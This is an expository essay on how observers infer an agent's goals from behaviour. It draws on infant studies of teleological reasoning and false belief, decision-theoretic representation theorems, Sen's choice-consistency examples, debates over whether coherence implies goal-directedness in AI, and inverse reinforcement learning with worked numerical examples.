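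Csibra and Gergely later dropped the claim about beliefs but kept the principle of rational action. Csibra leaves beliefs out because they would make no difference in these experiments. An infant could reason that the circle wants to reach the other circle and believes that the rectangle is solid, but would make the same predictions from the goal and the rectangle alone. For the same reason, the experiments cannot show that infants *don't* attribute beliefs.

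### How the two explanations might be related

Csibra and Gergely considered four ways in which an infant's teleological explanations might relate to the belief-desire explanations that older children and adults give. One possibility is that the two kinds of explanation are unrelated. People give causal explanations of both colliding balls and other people's thoughts without concluding that the two subjects are closely connected. Csibra and Gergely found this possibility implausible because people often work out what somebody wants from what the action achieves. Adults who see the jumping circle also readily describe it as wanting to reach the other circle.

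Teleological explanations might instead be abbreviations, so that "to get to the other side" is short for "because of a desire to be on the other side". In a weaker version of this view, infants understand that agents have beliefs but usually don't work out what those beliefs are. Most beliefs are true, so it is easier to look at the world. Csibra and Gergely admitted that their experiments were compatible with this view, but suggested a way to test it. Children with autism often have difficulty attributing mental states. If attributing goals depends on the same ability, they should have difficulty with that too. Csibra later reported that people with autism attribute goals to animated shapes as typical children do. This is evidence that the two abilities are separate, although somebody who understands beliefs might still find belief tasks hard because they require keeping two versions of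 the facts in mind.

Mental explanations might instead develop before teleological ones. A child who understands intentions could notice that actions usually end as the agent intended, and then start explaining actions by how they end. Csibra and Gergely objected that infants seem to understand goals at nine months, well before the earliest evidence they knew of for understanding mental causes. They also argued that infants need teleological reasoning to identify intentions, because infants cannot ask people what they intend, and the direction of a person's gaze or movement does not reveal it exactly.

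Csibra and Gergely themselves think that children extend teleological explanation to include states of affairs that are not real. The child attributes these to the agent's mind before the action, so that goals become desires and the surroundings become beliefs. They compare this to the introduction of imaginary numbers, which allowed mathematicians to take the square root of any real number. People still do most arithmetic without imaginary numbers, and an adult can likewise usually predict what somebody will do without thinking about that person's true beliefs.

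Extending the explanation to beliefs and desires helps an observer make sense of people who are mistaken or pretending, and provides new ways to influence them. An observer who thinks only about goals and surroundings can change an action only by changing the surroundings, for instance by blocking the path, but one who understands beliefs and desires can also inform, promise or plead.

On this account, explaining an action by a desire always involves a teleological step. The observer first finds an outcome that the behaviour is a sensible way to achieve in the circumstances, then attributes to the agent a desire for that outcome and beliefs about those circumstances. Even when people announce what they want, a listener still has to judge whether the action makes sense as a way to get it.

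The infant experiments mainly concern the order in which people acquire these abilities. Bennett claims that goals are more basic than desires, meaning that the concept of desire depends on the concept of a goal. Children might still learn the two concepts in either order.

### An observer with no concept of a mind

A thought experiment from the philosophy of mind addresses the conceptual question directly. A scientist who understands physics but has no concept of a mind is studying an unfamiliar blob, one centimetre across, at the foot of a rugged slope. In each trial, a mechanism releases a ball at the top, and within five seconds the ball drops out of one of two chutes, ten centimetres apart. In over 90% of trials, the blob ends up directly under the chute that the ball came out of. The blob never exceeds a certain speed. The scientist knows where it starts and finishes but has no record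 of its path.

She wants to predict which side of the line between the chutes the blob will be on after three seconds. She doesn't know how the blob works, so she can't calculate its movements forwards from the start. Instead she reasons from both its starting point and the correct chute. After three seconds the blob must be somewhere it could have reached from its starting point and from which it can still reach the correct chute in the remaining two seconds. Given its top speed, only places on that chute's side of the line meet both conditions.

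This reasoning can give a numerical bound. Suppose half of the trials use release settings that send the ball left 99% of the time, and the other half use settings that send it right 99% of the time. Suppose also that the blob ends up under the ball's chute in 90% of trials. The blob then misses the more likely chute in at most 11% of trials, because it misses the ball in 10% and the ball takes the less likely chute in 1%. Even if all these misses occurred with the "left" settings, they would make up only 22% of the trials with those settings, so the blob must go left in at least 78% of them.

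Tiny differences in the release determine which chute the ball comes out of. To describe the blob's behaviour without mentioning where the ball ends up, the scientist would need a long list of release settings with no visible pattern. "The blob goes where the ball will fall" is far shorter. If the ball went left whenever the mechanism released it to the left, she could predict the blob from the release just as easily.

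So far the observer has attributed something like a goal to the blob without attributing anything like a belief. But the same reasoning would work for a stone rolling down a hillside, and the blob might only be responding to a force like magnetism. Her success with the blob therefore supports only the weak form of the teleological premise.

In a second version, the slope is inside a lead-lined box in a vacuum, and the box closes soon after the ball is released. The scientist then switches on a magnetic field inside the box, which diverts the ball from the left chute to the right one. If she reasons only from the usual end state, she will expect the blob to go right. But if no change inside the closed box can affect the blob, it must move as it would have without the field. She should therefore expect it to go left, as it does in the thought experiment.

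To predict this, the scientist has to consider a situation that does not exist, in which the ball is still heading for the left chute. That situation plays the role of a belief, and being under the ball plays the role of a goal. Using only physics and her records of earlier trials, she has arrived at the rule that a system will do what would achieve its goal if its beliefs were true.

This is still as-if attribution, because the argument leaves open whether the blob has a mind. It also covers only mistakes caused by missing information, since the blob's "belief" is the most typical situation compatible with everything that has affected it. Boris had the right figures in front of him but misread his bank statement, so to predict his mistake, an observer would need to know how he had handled the information.

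### False belief as the dividing case

Psychologists use false beliefs to distinguish observers who consider beliefs from those who consider only goals and surroundings. In the best-known test, a doll called Sally puts a marble in a box and leaves. Another doll, Anne, then moves it to a second box. When Sally returns for the marble, an observer who considers only her goal and where the marble really is will expect her to go to the second box, while one who also considers her belief will expect her to go to the first.

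The test works only if the observer already knows what Sally wants. Michael and Christensen (2016), in *Flexible Goal Attribution in Early Mindreading*, point out that an observer who saw her approach the first box could conclude that her goal was to reach that box. Her behaviour would then look rational without a false belief. Surian and colleagues avoided this problem in their version by first showing infants an agent that consistently approached cheese rather than an apple.

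Children usually pass the spoken version from around age four. Younger children tend to say that Sally will look where the object really is, which is the answer that follows from the teleological stance. *Actions do not speak louder than words* describes this result as highly robust and replicable. But young children might fail for other reasons, such as difficulty with the question, so researchers developed tests that do not require speech. In 2005 Onishi and Baillargeon reported that infants in their second year were sensitive to false beliefs, and later studies reported signs of this sensitivity in the first year. *Core Moral Concepts and the Sense of Fairness in Human Infants*, a more recent review, still counts many such studies as evidence that infants attribute beliefs.

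Attempts to replicate these findings have had little success. Southgate, Senju and Csibra reported in 2007 that 25-month-olds looked towards the place where a mistaken agent was about to search. In *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018) did not find this effect in 48 two- to three-year-olds or in a later, tightly controlled study of 78 children aged 25 months.

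In *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), who included two of the original researchers, then tested 160 children in two laboratories, keeping as close as possible to the original films and procedure. Only about half of the children looked towards the place where the agent was about to act. If children do not predict the action, researchers cannot tell from their eye movements whether they take false beliefs into account. The researchers therefore drew no conclusion about whether infants understand minds, but said that the original study, an important piece of evidence that they do, could no longer support that claim.

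Other methods have produced mixed results. Doerrenberg, Rakoczy and Liszkowski (2018) gave 66 two-year-olds four kinds of test and could not replicate the results of those based on anticipatory looking or on interaction with an adult. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) fully replicated evidence that two-year-olds are sensitive to ignorance. But in their looking-time tests, 18-month-olds seemed to have no clear expectation about what an agent with a false belief would do. Ignorance is an easier case because the observer only has to notice that an agent lacks information, and does not have to work out what the agent would do if something false were true.

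Woo (2022) reports a newer positive finding in *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*. Toddlers watched agents open boxes for somebody who wanted a particular toy. When the agents did not know that the toy had moved, toddlers preferred the one who opened the box where it used to be. That agent had apparently meant to help, but had failed.

Poulin-Dubois and Rakoczy (2018) called the question open and urged researchers to collaborate on a larger study. The ManyBabies consortium has since run such studies across many laboratories. Its second project, ManyBabies 2, set out to test the simpler distinction between knowledge and ignorance, using the anticipatory looks of adults and of toddlers aged 18 to 27 months. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) lists it among several projects whose results were null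 or the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Another of these projects, involving 37 laboratories, did not find the expected preference for helpful agents over unhelpful ones. That calls for caution about Woo's result, which also depends on which agents toddlers prefer.

McMillan and colleagues also warn that longer looking may indicate surprise, interest, confusion or preference, and that experiments rarely distinguish between these. This warning also applies to the jumping circle experiment. The evidence that infants attribute goals is still stronger than the evidence that they attribute false beliefs, because it includes the control condition, the independent replication of the chase experiment, and the forehead experiment, which used a different method.

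### Preferences and what the agent can see

Michael and Christensen argue that infants do more than the teleological stance allows, even when nobody has a false belief. They mainly criticize an intermediate theory by Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill, in which infants have a simple system for keeping track of agents. This system represents a goal as the function of a movement. It also records where an agent last encountered an object, which Apperly and Butterfill call "registration", a word Bennett used for a similar purpose. A registration can be false if somebody moves the object, so infants could pass some false-belief tests without a full concept of belief.

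Michael and Christensen object that a movement often does not reveal its goal. Somebody reaching for a tap is probably turning it on if the water is off, but may be turning it off or adjusting the flow if the water is running. The surroundings help in this case, but in others an observer needs to know what the particular agent likes. Several experiments suggest that infants use such information.

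In 2005 Luo and Baillargeon showed five-month-olds a box that moved by itself and repeatedly approached a cone. Some infants also saw a cylinder, which the box never approached. Only these infants later expected the box to choose the cone over the cylinder. They seem to have treated the earlier approaches as evidence of a preference only when the box had an alternative. If the infants had merely learned to associate the box with the cone, both groups should have expected it to choose the cone. Buresh and Woodward found that infants of 9 and 12 months did not expect a second person to share the first person's choice, which suggests that they attributed the preference to the person rather than just seeing the object as attractive.

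Infants also seem to consider what an agent can see. In a 2007 experiment by Luo and Baillargeon, an agent repeatedly chose one object while a second was present. Infants aged 12.5 months expected the agent to choose the same object again if the agent had been able to see the second one, but not if it had been hidden. Luo reported in 2011 that 10-month-olds did not attribute a preference to an agent who believed, truly or falsely, that only one object was present.

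These findings also need larger replications, and most can be explained without assuming that infants attribute beliefs. An infant could count an object as an option only when nothing blocks the agent's view of it, which is a fact about the surroundings. Luo's false-belief result is harder to explain this way, because what the agent can see at the time does not determine which objects it thinks are there. Whether or not infants attribute beliefs, they have to consider which options were available from the agent's position. If an agent takes the only object it knows about, this shows that it will take that object, but not that it prefers it to anything else.

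## Does a preference ordering say what an agent is aiming at?

Someone who repeatedly sees a shopper choose apples over pears learns how the shopper ranks them, but not what the apples are for. The shopper may want to eat them, bake with them or feed a horse. Decision theorists have worked out in detail what follows from a consistent ranking, and their main theorems require no information about the agent's aims.

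### Deriving utilities from preferences

AI researchers often assume that a utility function can represent what a person wants. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues explain in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that representation theorems support this assumption. According to these theorems, a utility function can represent any preference ordering that meets certain conditions.

The best-known theorem, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, concerns preferences over lotteries with known probabilities. Its first two conditions are completeness and transitivity. The third, continuity, requires that for a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, some lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam is exactly as good as Bangkok. The fourth, independence, requires that because she prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, she also prefers a coin toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam to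 one between Bangkok and Amsterdam, and that the same holds for any other odds and any other third option.

If her preferences meet all four conditions, there is a utility function u such that she ranks lottery L at least as high as lottery M exactly when

p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ) ≥ q₁u(x₁) + … + qₙu(xₙ),

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities that L and M give to outcome xᵢ. Only the zero point and the unit of u are arbitrary. An observer who knows that she is indifferent between Bangkok and a three-in-four chance of Cardiff can predict that she will turn down Bangkok for an 80% chance, without knowing why she likes Cardiff.

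Leonard Savage's theorem derives both a utility function and a unique probability function from an agent's preferences, rather than taking the probabilities as given. For example, an agent who would rather win £100 if it rains than if it stays dry must give rain a probability above one half. The agent ranks acts, each of which leads to some outcome in every possible state of the world, and her ranking must meet Savage's conditions. The main one is the "sure-thing principle", which says that if two acts have the same outcome in some states, the choice between them must not depend on what that shared outcome is. Savage also requires, among other things, that the agent rank outcomes the same way in every state, and that the size of a prize not affect which event she would rather bet on.

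In Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker's theory, an agent ranks propositions, including propositions about her own actions. If A and B cannot both be true and she prefers A to B, then "A or B" must rank between them. A further condition, impartiality, ensures that different tests of whether two propositions are equally probable give the same answer. Given these conditions and some technical assumptions, the agent can be assigned probabilities and utilities so that a proposition's utility is the average utility of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. The same ordering usually fits several different pairs of probability and utility functions, so even a complete ranking may not fully determine the agent's beliefs.

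All these conditions are about how preferences fit together. They allow an agent to want almost anything, and they do not require her to calculate utilities. Unless there is separate evidence that she calculates them, saying that she maximises expected utility means only that she chooses as if she did.

### The second-largest slice

The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. In one of his examples, a guest chooses a slice of cake. Slice x is small, y is bigger and z is bigger still. The guest takes x when the plate holds only x and y, but takes y when it also holds z.

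No ranking of the three slices produces both choices, because the guest chooses x over y on one occasion and y over x on the other. The two choices violate Chernoff's condition, one of the weakest consistency conditions in the theory of choice. Under this condition, someone who chooses x and rejects y from a short menu must not choose y from a longer menu that still includes x.

But suppose the guest wants as much cake as possible without taking the largest slice, which would be rude. With only x and y on the plate, y is the largest, so the guest takes x. When a larger slice, z, is added, the guest can take y. Both choices serve this aim. If the guest cared only about how each slice tastes, at least one choice would be a mistake, since adding z does not change the taste of x or y.

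A change in beliefs can produce the same pattern. *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu, 2009) discusses an older example by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. A diner whose menu lists only steak and fish orders fish. When the waiter adds that frog's legs and fried snails are also available, the diner switches to steak. The diner thinks only good restaurants serve frog's legs, and trusts only a good restaurant to cook steak. The diner has learned something about the steak, whereas the guest learned nothing new about slice y. An observer who knew only what each person chose from each menu could not tell the two explanations apart.

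Economists have tried to restore consistency by describing the choices differently. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, first remove the options that a social norm forbids, then ask whether the person chose the best remaining option. For the cake, the norm removes y from the smaller plate and z from the larger one. The guest's choices then fit an ordinary ranking in which bigger slices are better. Bhattacharyya and colleagues object that people sometimes break norms. Someone who loves mangoes and has not had one for five years may take the last mango at a party, although they would leave the last pear.

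Another method is to include the menu in the description of each option, so that "y from a plate of two" and "y from a plate of three" become different options. Bhattacharyya and colleagues show that if every option includes its whole menu, no set of choices can violate the consistency conditions, because no option ever appears on two menus. The conditions are a useful test only if an economist decides which differences between menus matter, and that depends on what the chooser cares about. Bhattacharyya and colleagues therefore conclude that redescribing the options leaves Sen's argument intact.

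Baccelli (2013), in *Le comportement et le concept de choix*, is less convinced by some of Sen's examples. In one, a person accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but stays at home if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. Baccelli points out that this depends on the order of the offers. If the offer of cocaine had come first, the person would have gone on refusing the tea, and the choices would have been consistent. He uses such cases to question whether every consistency condition has exceptions, but he thinks they strengthen Sen's other claim, that a consistency condition is binding only given assumptions about the person's preferences.

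Knowing the guest's aim also helps with prediction. If the host adds a fourth slice, bigger than z, an observer who knows the aim will expect the guest to take z. An observer who has only a list of past menus and the guest's choice from each has no basis for a prediction, because this menu is new.

### A utility function for any policy

Redescription can also make any behaviour over time look consistent. Suppose a policy picks one action after each history, where a history is everything the system has observed and done so far. A utility function can assign 1 to a complete history if every action in it is the one the policy picks, and 0 otherwise. A system that follows the policy is certain to get the maximum score of 1, so the policy maximises expected utility. If the policy sometimes chooses at random, the function can assign 1 to every history that contains only actions the policy might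 take. The policy still maximises this function, although other policies may do so too.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah used a version of this construction in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). He was replying to an argument that very capable AI systems will have consistent preferences, so they will maximise expected utility, and will therefore pursue goals in potentially dangerous ways. Shah's counterexamples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with "A". Both maximise a utility function over histories, but neither seems to be pursuing a goal.

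The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not help show what an agent is aiming at, because most of its conditions concern lotteries. An observer who sees only which history a system brings about can treat the system's preferences as consistent by ranking that history above the others. The theorem can be more informative when the outcomes are states of the world at a particular moment, but Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI system's utility function will be about such states.

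His construction makes the weak form of the teleological premise trivial unless there is some limit on what counts as an end. If "behaving exactly like this" is an end, all behaviour is a good means to some end. An observer also can't use the resulting utility function to predict anything, because they have to know the whole policy before they can write the function down.

Shah's preceding essay, *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018), describes what a goal adds to a preference ordering. Two programs play noughts and crosses identically, but one works out the best move from the rules and the other looks up each move in a table. If someone reverses the rules so that three in a row loses, the first program will still play perfectly, while the second will keep making moves that used to win. An observer who had seen only ordinary games would have attributed the same preferences to both.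 Shah suggests that a system has a goal if people can predict what it will do in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve that goal. He excludes goals such as "follow this policy", but admits that he does not know how to draw the line in theory.

Ronny Fernandez proposed in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) that behaviour is goal-directed if the shortest computer program that predicts it works by treating the system as a maximiser of expected utility. To predict the twitching robot, a program only has to print "twitch" repeatedly. A program that modelled the world, evaluated every possible movement and then chose the twitch would be longer and no more accurate. For a system that reaches the same outcome by many different routes, a program that mentions the outcome may be shorter than one that doesn't.

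Fernandez also gives a looser version, in which a system seems goal-directed to an observer if treating it as a maximiser is that observer's best way of predicting it. Shah replied that for many people without technical knowledge, the best model of a laptop is that it is pursuing some goal, which is no reason to fear that laptops will take over the world. This is a good objection to the looser version, but not to the version about the shortest program, which doesn't depend on what the observer knows. However, no general method exists for finding the shortest program. Brevity may also be better evidence of whether a system has a goal than of which goal it has, since Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that a preference for simple explanations does not separate a person's goals from their mistakes.

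Grace (2021) argues instead, in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, that consistency depends on the preferences a system actually has. In her example, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and later accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and cannot go to the morning classes. If the program has a preference for better memberships and a preference for saving money, and weighs them differently each time, it is wasting money by its own standards, even though an observer could say that it wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. The program or its makers would then have a reason to fix the inconsistent weighting.

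Grace therefore accepts that any behaviour *could* be consistent, but thinks pressure towards consistency makes some behaviour more likely than others. A system that stops working against itself will usually pursue roughly what it pursued before, but more effectively. She does not know how strong this pressure is, and notes that it has not made humans consistent. She also says the argument may not apply to a system that has no preferences beyond a tendency to behave in certain ways.

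That last concession matters most for inferring goals, because Grace's argument is about how systems with internal preferences are likely to change, and an observer who sees only the behaviour does not know whether a system has such preferences. Shah does not deny that people will probably build systems that pursue goals, and he expects a system that explicitly represents a utility function and maximises it to be goal-driven in most cases. But he argues that such conclusions need evidence about how people build AI systems or how those systems work, because consistency alone does not support them.

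### Means and ends

Even an accurate utility function may not show which outcomes an agent wants for their own sake. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, De Font-Reaulx (2025) gives the example of Miriam, who gets vaccinated because she does not want to catch flu. A utility function can give high numbers to both being vaccinated and being free of flu, but he argues that it cannot show that she values the vaccination *because* it helps her avoid flu.

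He proposes calculating the value of an outcome as its intrinsic value plus the difference it makes to other things the agent cares about:

V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + … + Impact(o, xₙ).

Here r(o) is the intrinsic value of outcome o. Impact(o, x) is the expected value of what happens regarding x if o occurs, minus the expected value if o does not. Suppose Miriam gives flu a value of −100 and staying well a value of 0, and believes vaccination reduces her risk from 30% to 10%. Her expected value is −10 with the vaccine and −30 without it. Vaccination has no intrinsic value for her, so its total value is 20.

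Another woman, Nora, thinks the vaccine is useless but is proud of her complete vaccination record. Being vaccinated has an intrinsic value of 20 for her and affects nothing else. Miriam also values vaccination at 20, and both women book an appointment. If they learn that a pill prevents flu completely, Miriam may cancel her appointment, but Nora will keep hers. We can predict this difference from an explanation of the form "in order to avoid flu", but not from the number 20.

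An observer can also use means-end relations to infer values that a person has never acted on. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin does not want a scorpion in the bedroom, because the cousin probably wants to stay healthy. De Font-Reaulx thinks that researchers who infer reward functions from behaviour miss such inferences because they treat a reward function as a utility function.

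De Font-Reaulx's claim that a utility function *cannot* represent these relations is too strong if the function covers enough detail. Once it is certain whether she will have flu, Miriam does not care whether she is vaccinated, whereas Nora still prefers to be. The two women can therefore be distinguished by their probabilities together with a utility function over the four combinations of being vaccinated or not and having flu or not. De Font-Reaulx himself says that Jeffrey and Bolker's theory can represent Miriam's case.

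Everyday choices rarely provide this much detail, because nobody offers Miriam a choice between being vaccinated and unvaccinated with her health guaranteed either way. Even a complete set of utilities and probabilities would show only that vaccination is a good means to something she values. Like Davidson's man who has a reason to exercise but exercises for a different one, she might have booked the appointment only because her employer told her to.

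Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue more broadly that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a theory that starts with preferences leaves out what explains them. The criticism is compatible with the representation theorems, which concern what follows from a set of preferences, not where those preferences come from.

### Patterns in choice or states of mind

In *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Beck (2024) traces the revealed preference view, that preferences are only patterns in choice, to Paul Samuelson's work in 1938. Samuelson wanted to remove utility from economics because economists could not measure it. His successors instead found ways to construct utility functions from choices, and economists now use these functions to predict choices from new menus. Someone can use these methods without believing that preferences are only patterns in choice. Beck criticises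 that further claim, which he calls behaviourism about preferences in economics.

He begins with two standard objections. The first is that choices reveal preferences only to someone who knows what the agent believes. If Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi because he thinks it is avocado, an observer who concludes that he likes eating wasabi by the spoonful will make bad predictions. The second is that a preference cannot cause or explain choices if it only summarises them.

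The philosopher Johanna Thoma has defended behaviourism against these objections. Beck reports that she thinks it has the advantage of letting economists ignore how people make decisions, so their theories don't depend on disputed psychology and apply to agents who decide in very different ways. Beck answers that functionalism has the same advantage. Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, regardless of what it is made of or how it works inside. An economist can therefore treat preferences as real causes of behaviour without knowing how they work inside the agent.

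Thoma's main argument against such alternatives uses the example of a woman who drinks coffee one day because she prefers the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. To fit both choices into one consistent ordering, an economist has to say that she prefers coffee on relaxed days and tea on days with important meetings. Thoma argues that ordinary desires are much less specific than this, so preferences in economics do not play the role that desires play in everyday explanations. There is little evidence that people usually form such specific preferences by thinking the options through, though they could, and on a relaxed day this woman can choose coffee without thinking about meetings at all. Beck replies that Thoma is mistaken about what functionalists take preferences to be.

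A functionalist can say that the woman has a specific preference if something in her reliably produces the right choice on each kind of day. This answers the objection that she never consciously formed one. But the preference still does not state her aims. She makes both choices because she likes the taste of coffee and wants to stay calm when it matters. Someone who knows these two aims can predict that she may drink decaffeinated coffee before her next meeting, an option missing from the ordering of coffee and tea.

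## What does inverse reinforcement learning assume about the agent it observes?

Researchers who use inverse reinforcement learning hope to find a reward function that still applies when the options change, as the coffee drinker's two aims do. To infer one from recorded behaviour, they must make assumptions about how an agent with a given reward function would behave.

### From behaviour to rewards

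Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step. It consists of states, actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a reward function, and a discount factor γ below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. In basic IRL, researchers know all of these except the reward function. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of an expert driver. The states are the car's possible positions and orientations, the actions are signals to the steering wheel and brakes, and a simulator supplies the probabilities. The data are a list of states and the action the driver took in each.

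Two quantities connect rewards with behaviour. The value of a state, V(s), is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it starts there and follows its policy. The value of an action, Q(s, a), is the total it can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. A policy is optimal if, in every state, it chooses an action with the highest Q.

Ng and Russell used this fact in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* to find all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. If rewards depend only on the state, every action available in a state earns the same immediate reward, so actions differ only in where they lead. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the resulting condition. A policy π is optimal if, for every state s and every action a,

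Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where each sum runs over the possible next states s′. In other words, the agent's choice leads on average to states at least as valuable as those any other action would lead to.

The values depend on the unknown rewards. For a known policy, V = (I − γP)⁻¹R, where V is the list of values, R is the list of rewards, P is the table of transition probabilities under that policy and I is the identity matrix. Substituting this expression for V into the condition gives a set of linear inequalities in the rewards, which a computer can solve efficiently.

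The inequalities concern only whether the policy is a good means to a high total reward, not why the agent follows it. They therefore express the weak form of the teleological premise. They are also easy to satisfy, because if every reward is zero, all actions are equally good and every policy is optimal. Ng and Russell therefore preferred reward functions that make the agent's choices much better than the next best ones and, as The Gradient explains, functions with small rewards. These preferences help choose among the solutions, but the behaviour does not support them. As Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note, even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward function.

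### Agents that make mistakes

A driver who takes one wrong turn on the way home has not behaved optimally, so the inequalities may rule out the correct reward function. Many later methods allow for mistakes by assuming only that better actions are more probable.

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), treat each action as a piece of evidence. In their model, an agent with reward function R takes action a in state s with probability

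P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q*(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all available actions a′, and Q* is the value of an action if the agent behaves optimally afterwards. The number β represents how reliably the agent chooses good actions. At β = 0 it acts at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always choosing the best action. Multiplying these probabilities over all the recorded actions shows how well R explains the behaviour. Bayes' rule then combines the result with a prior probability for R, which represents what the observer thought before seeing any behaviour. An observer who expects a few goal states and many unimportant ones can choose a prior that favours reward functions of that kind.

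Ramachandran and Amir assume that the agent "is attempting to maximize" its total reward and that its policy does not change over time. The first assumption goes beyond the weak form of the premise, because it concerns what the agent is trying to do. They tested their method on two kinds of simulated agent. One had learned from rewards but had stopped before its policy was optimal, and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. Their method inferred rewards closer to the true ones than Ng and Russell's method did. But every simulated agent had a reward function and pursued it, if imperfectly. The experiment therefore shows that the method tolerates mistakes by the agent, but it does not show what the method would infer from an agent with no objective.

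*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) applies a similar rule to whole paths, making the probability of a path proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them start along the same road. A model that compares one action at a time gives those two routes a probability of 25% each and the third 50%, whereas Ziebart and colleagues' model gives each route a probability of one third.

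They also derive the exponential rule differently. They describe each route by features, such as the miles it covers on each type of road and the number of left turns, and look for a probability distribution over routes whose average features match those of the recorded routes. Many distributions do, so they choose the one with the highest entropy, which favours no route more than the match requires. When the effects of actions are certain, this distribution has exactly the exponential form. The derivation therefore relies on a rule for avoiding unsupported assumptions in modelling, rather than on a theory of how drivers make mistakes.

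Ziebart and colleagues applied the model to more than 100,000 miles of recorded trips by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They tested it on 7,403 trips not used for training, giving it the start and destination of each. On average, its most probable route matched 78.8% of the distance the driver covered, compared with 77.3% for the action-by-action model and 72.4% for a model that always predicted the fastest route. The learned weights therefore helped to predict new trips, although these were by the same group of drivers on the same roads.

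According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, 2025), most IRL algorithms use one of three rationality models: the agent is perfectly optimal, follows the exponential rule for actions, or maximises its reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. The third model can represent an agent that avoids plans in which a small mistake would greatly reduce its reward. All three allow an observer to treat an action as evidence about what the agent values.

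### A robot in a corridor

Suppose a robot stands in the middle of a corridor nine squares long. Its goal is either the left end or the right end, which an observer considers equally likely. Each step earns a reward of −1 until the robot reaches its goal. If the goal is d steps away, stepping towards it and then taking the shortest route earns −d in total. Stepping away first earns −(d + 2), because the robot has to take the wasted step and then undo it. A step towards the goal is therefore worth 2 more than a step away from it.

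With β = 1, the robot steps towards its goal with probability e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88, and away from it with probability 0.12. A step to the left is therefore e², or about 7.4, times as probable if the goal is on the left as if it is on the right. After three steps to the left, the ratio is e⁶, or about 403 to 1, so the observer should be 99.8% sure the goal is on the left.

With β = 0.5, the same three steps favour the left goal by only about 20 to 1. If the robot were perfectly optimal, a single step would be enough to identify the goal. If its steps did not depend on its goal, the ratio would stay at 1 to 1 however long the observer watched. She sees the same movements in every case, so what she can infer from them about the goal depends on the rationality model.

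### How closely people's judgements fit the model

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, tested whether people infer goals in this way. Participants watched animations of a dot moving through a simple maze with three marked goals. A wall stood in the way, sometimes with a gap the dot could pass through. The animation paused before the dot reached a goal, and participants rated how likely each goal was. The researchers compared the average ratings with several versions of a model that works like the corridor example, with larger penalties for longer movements.

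In the first experiment, 16 people rated 99 animations. Predictions from the version in which the dot kept a single goal throughout had a correlation of 0.82 with their ratings, compared with 0.97 for the version in which the goal could occasionally change. A rule of thumb, that the dot's goal is probably whatever it last moved towards, did almost as well at 0.96.

The rule of thumb failed mainly on animations in which the dot's latest moves fitted A and B equally well. In some of these, the dot had earlier gone round the wall, although going through a gap in it would have been a shorter way to B. People rated A nearly twice as likely as B, but the rule of thumb rated the two almost equally likely. People were considering what the dot would have done with the other goal, which the model also calculates.

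In the second experiment, 16 people saw a longer path and judged what the dot's goal had been at an earlier point. The version with changing goals correlated with their ratings at 0.95, compared with 0.91 for the rule of thumb and 0.57 for the version with a single goal.

In the third experiment, 23 people watched the dot take one or more paths to a goal, then judged which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. If the dot had repeatedly made a detour through the same square, they expected it to do so again. A version of the model in which the dot could have a subgoal on the way had a correlation of 0.96 with their judgements. The version with a single goal had a correlation of −0.03, because it always predicted the direct route.

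Baker and colleagues point out that an observer could explain *any* path perfectly by adding enough subgoals. Shah's utility function for the twitching robot has the same problem. Baker and colleagues limit this problem by giving complicated goals a lower prior probability in their model, so an observer needs to see a large or repeated detour before inferring a subgoal.

These are close fits, although the experiments were small, the mazes were simple and no single version of the model was best throughout. But the researchers had told participants that the dots were intelligent aliens and, in the first two experiments, that the aliens were moving towards marked goals. Participants did not have to decide whether the movement served an end. The dots themselves had no goals, because the researchers had designed their paths. The experiments are good evidence that people use something like the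 rationality model when they believe they are watching an agent, but not that the model is true of any particular system.

### Preferences or ends

Someone could argue that IRL requires only the intentional premise that the agent has coherent preferences and that the observer knows what its actions lead to. Total reward ranks paths much as a utility function ranks outcomes. Skalse relates IRL to revealed preferences, and an encyclopedia entry, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gives "intent recognition" as another name for the method.

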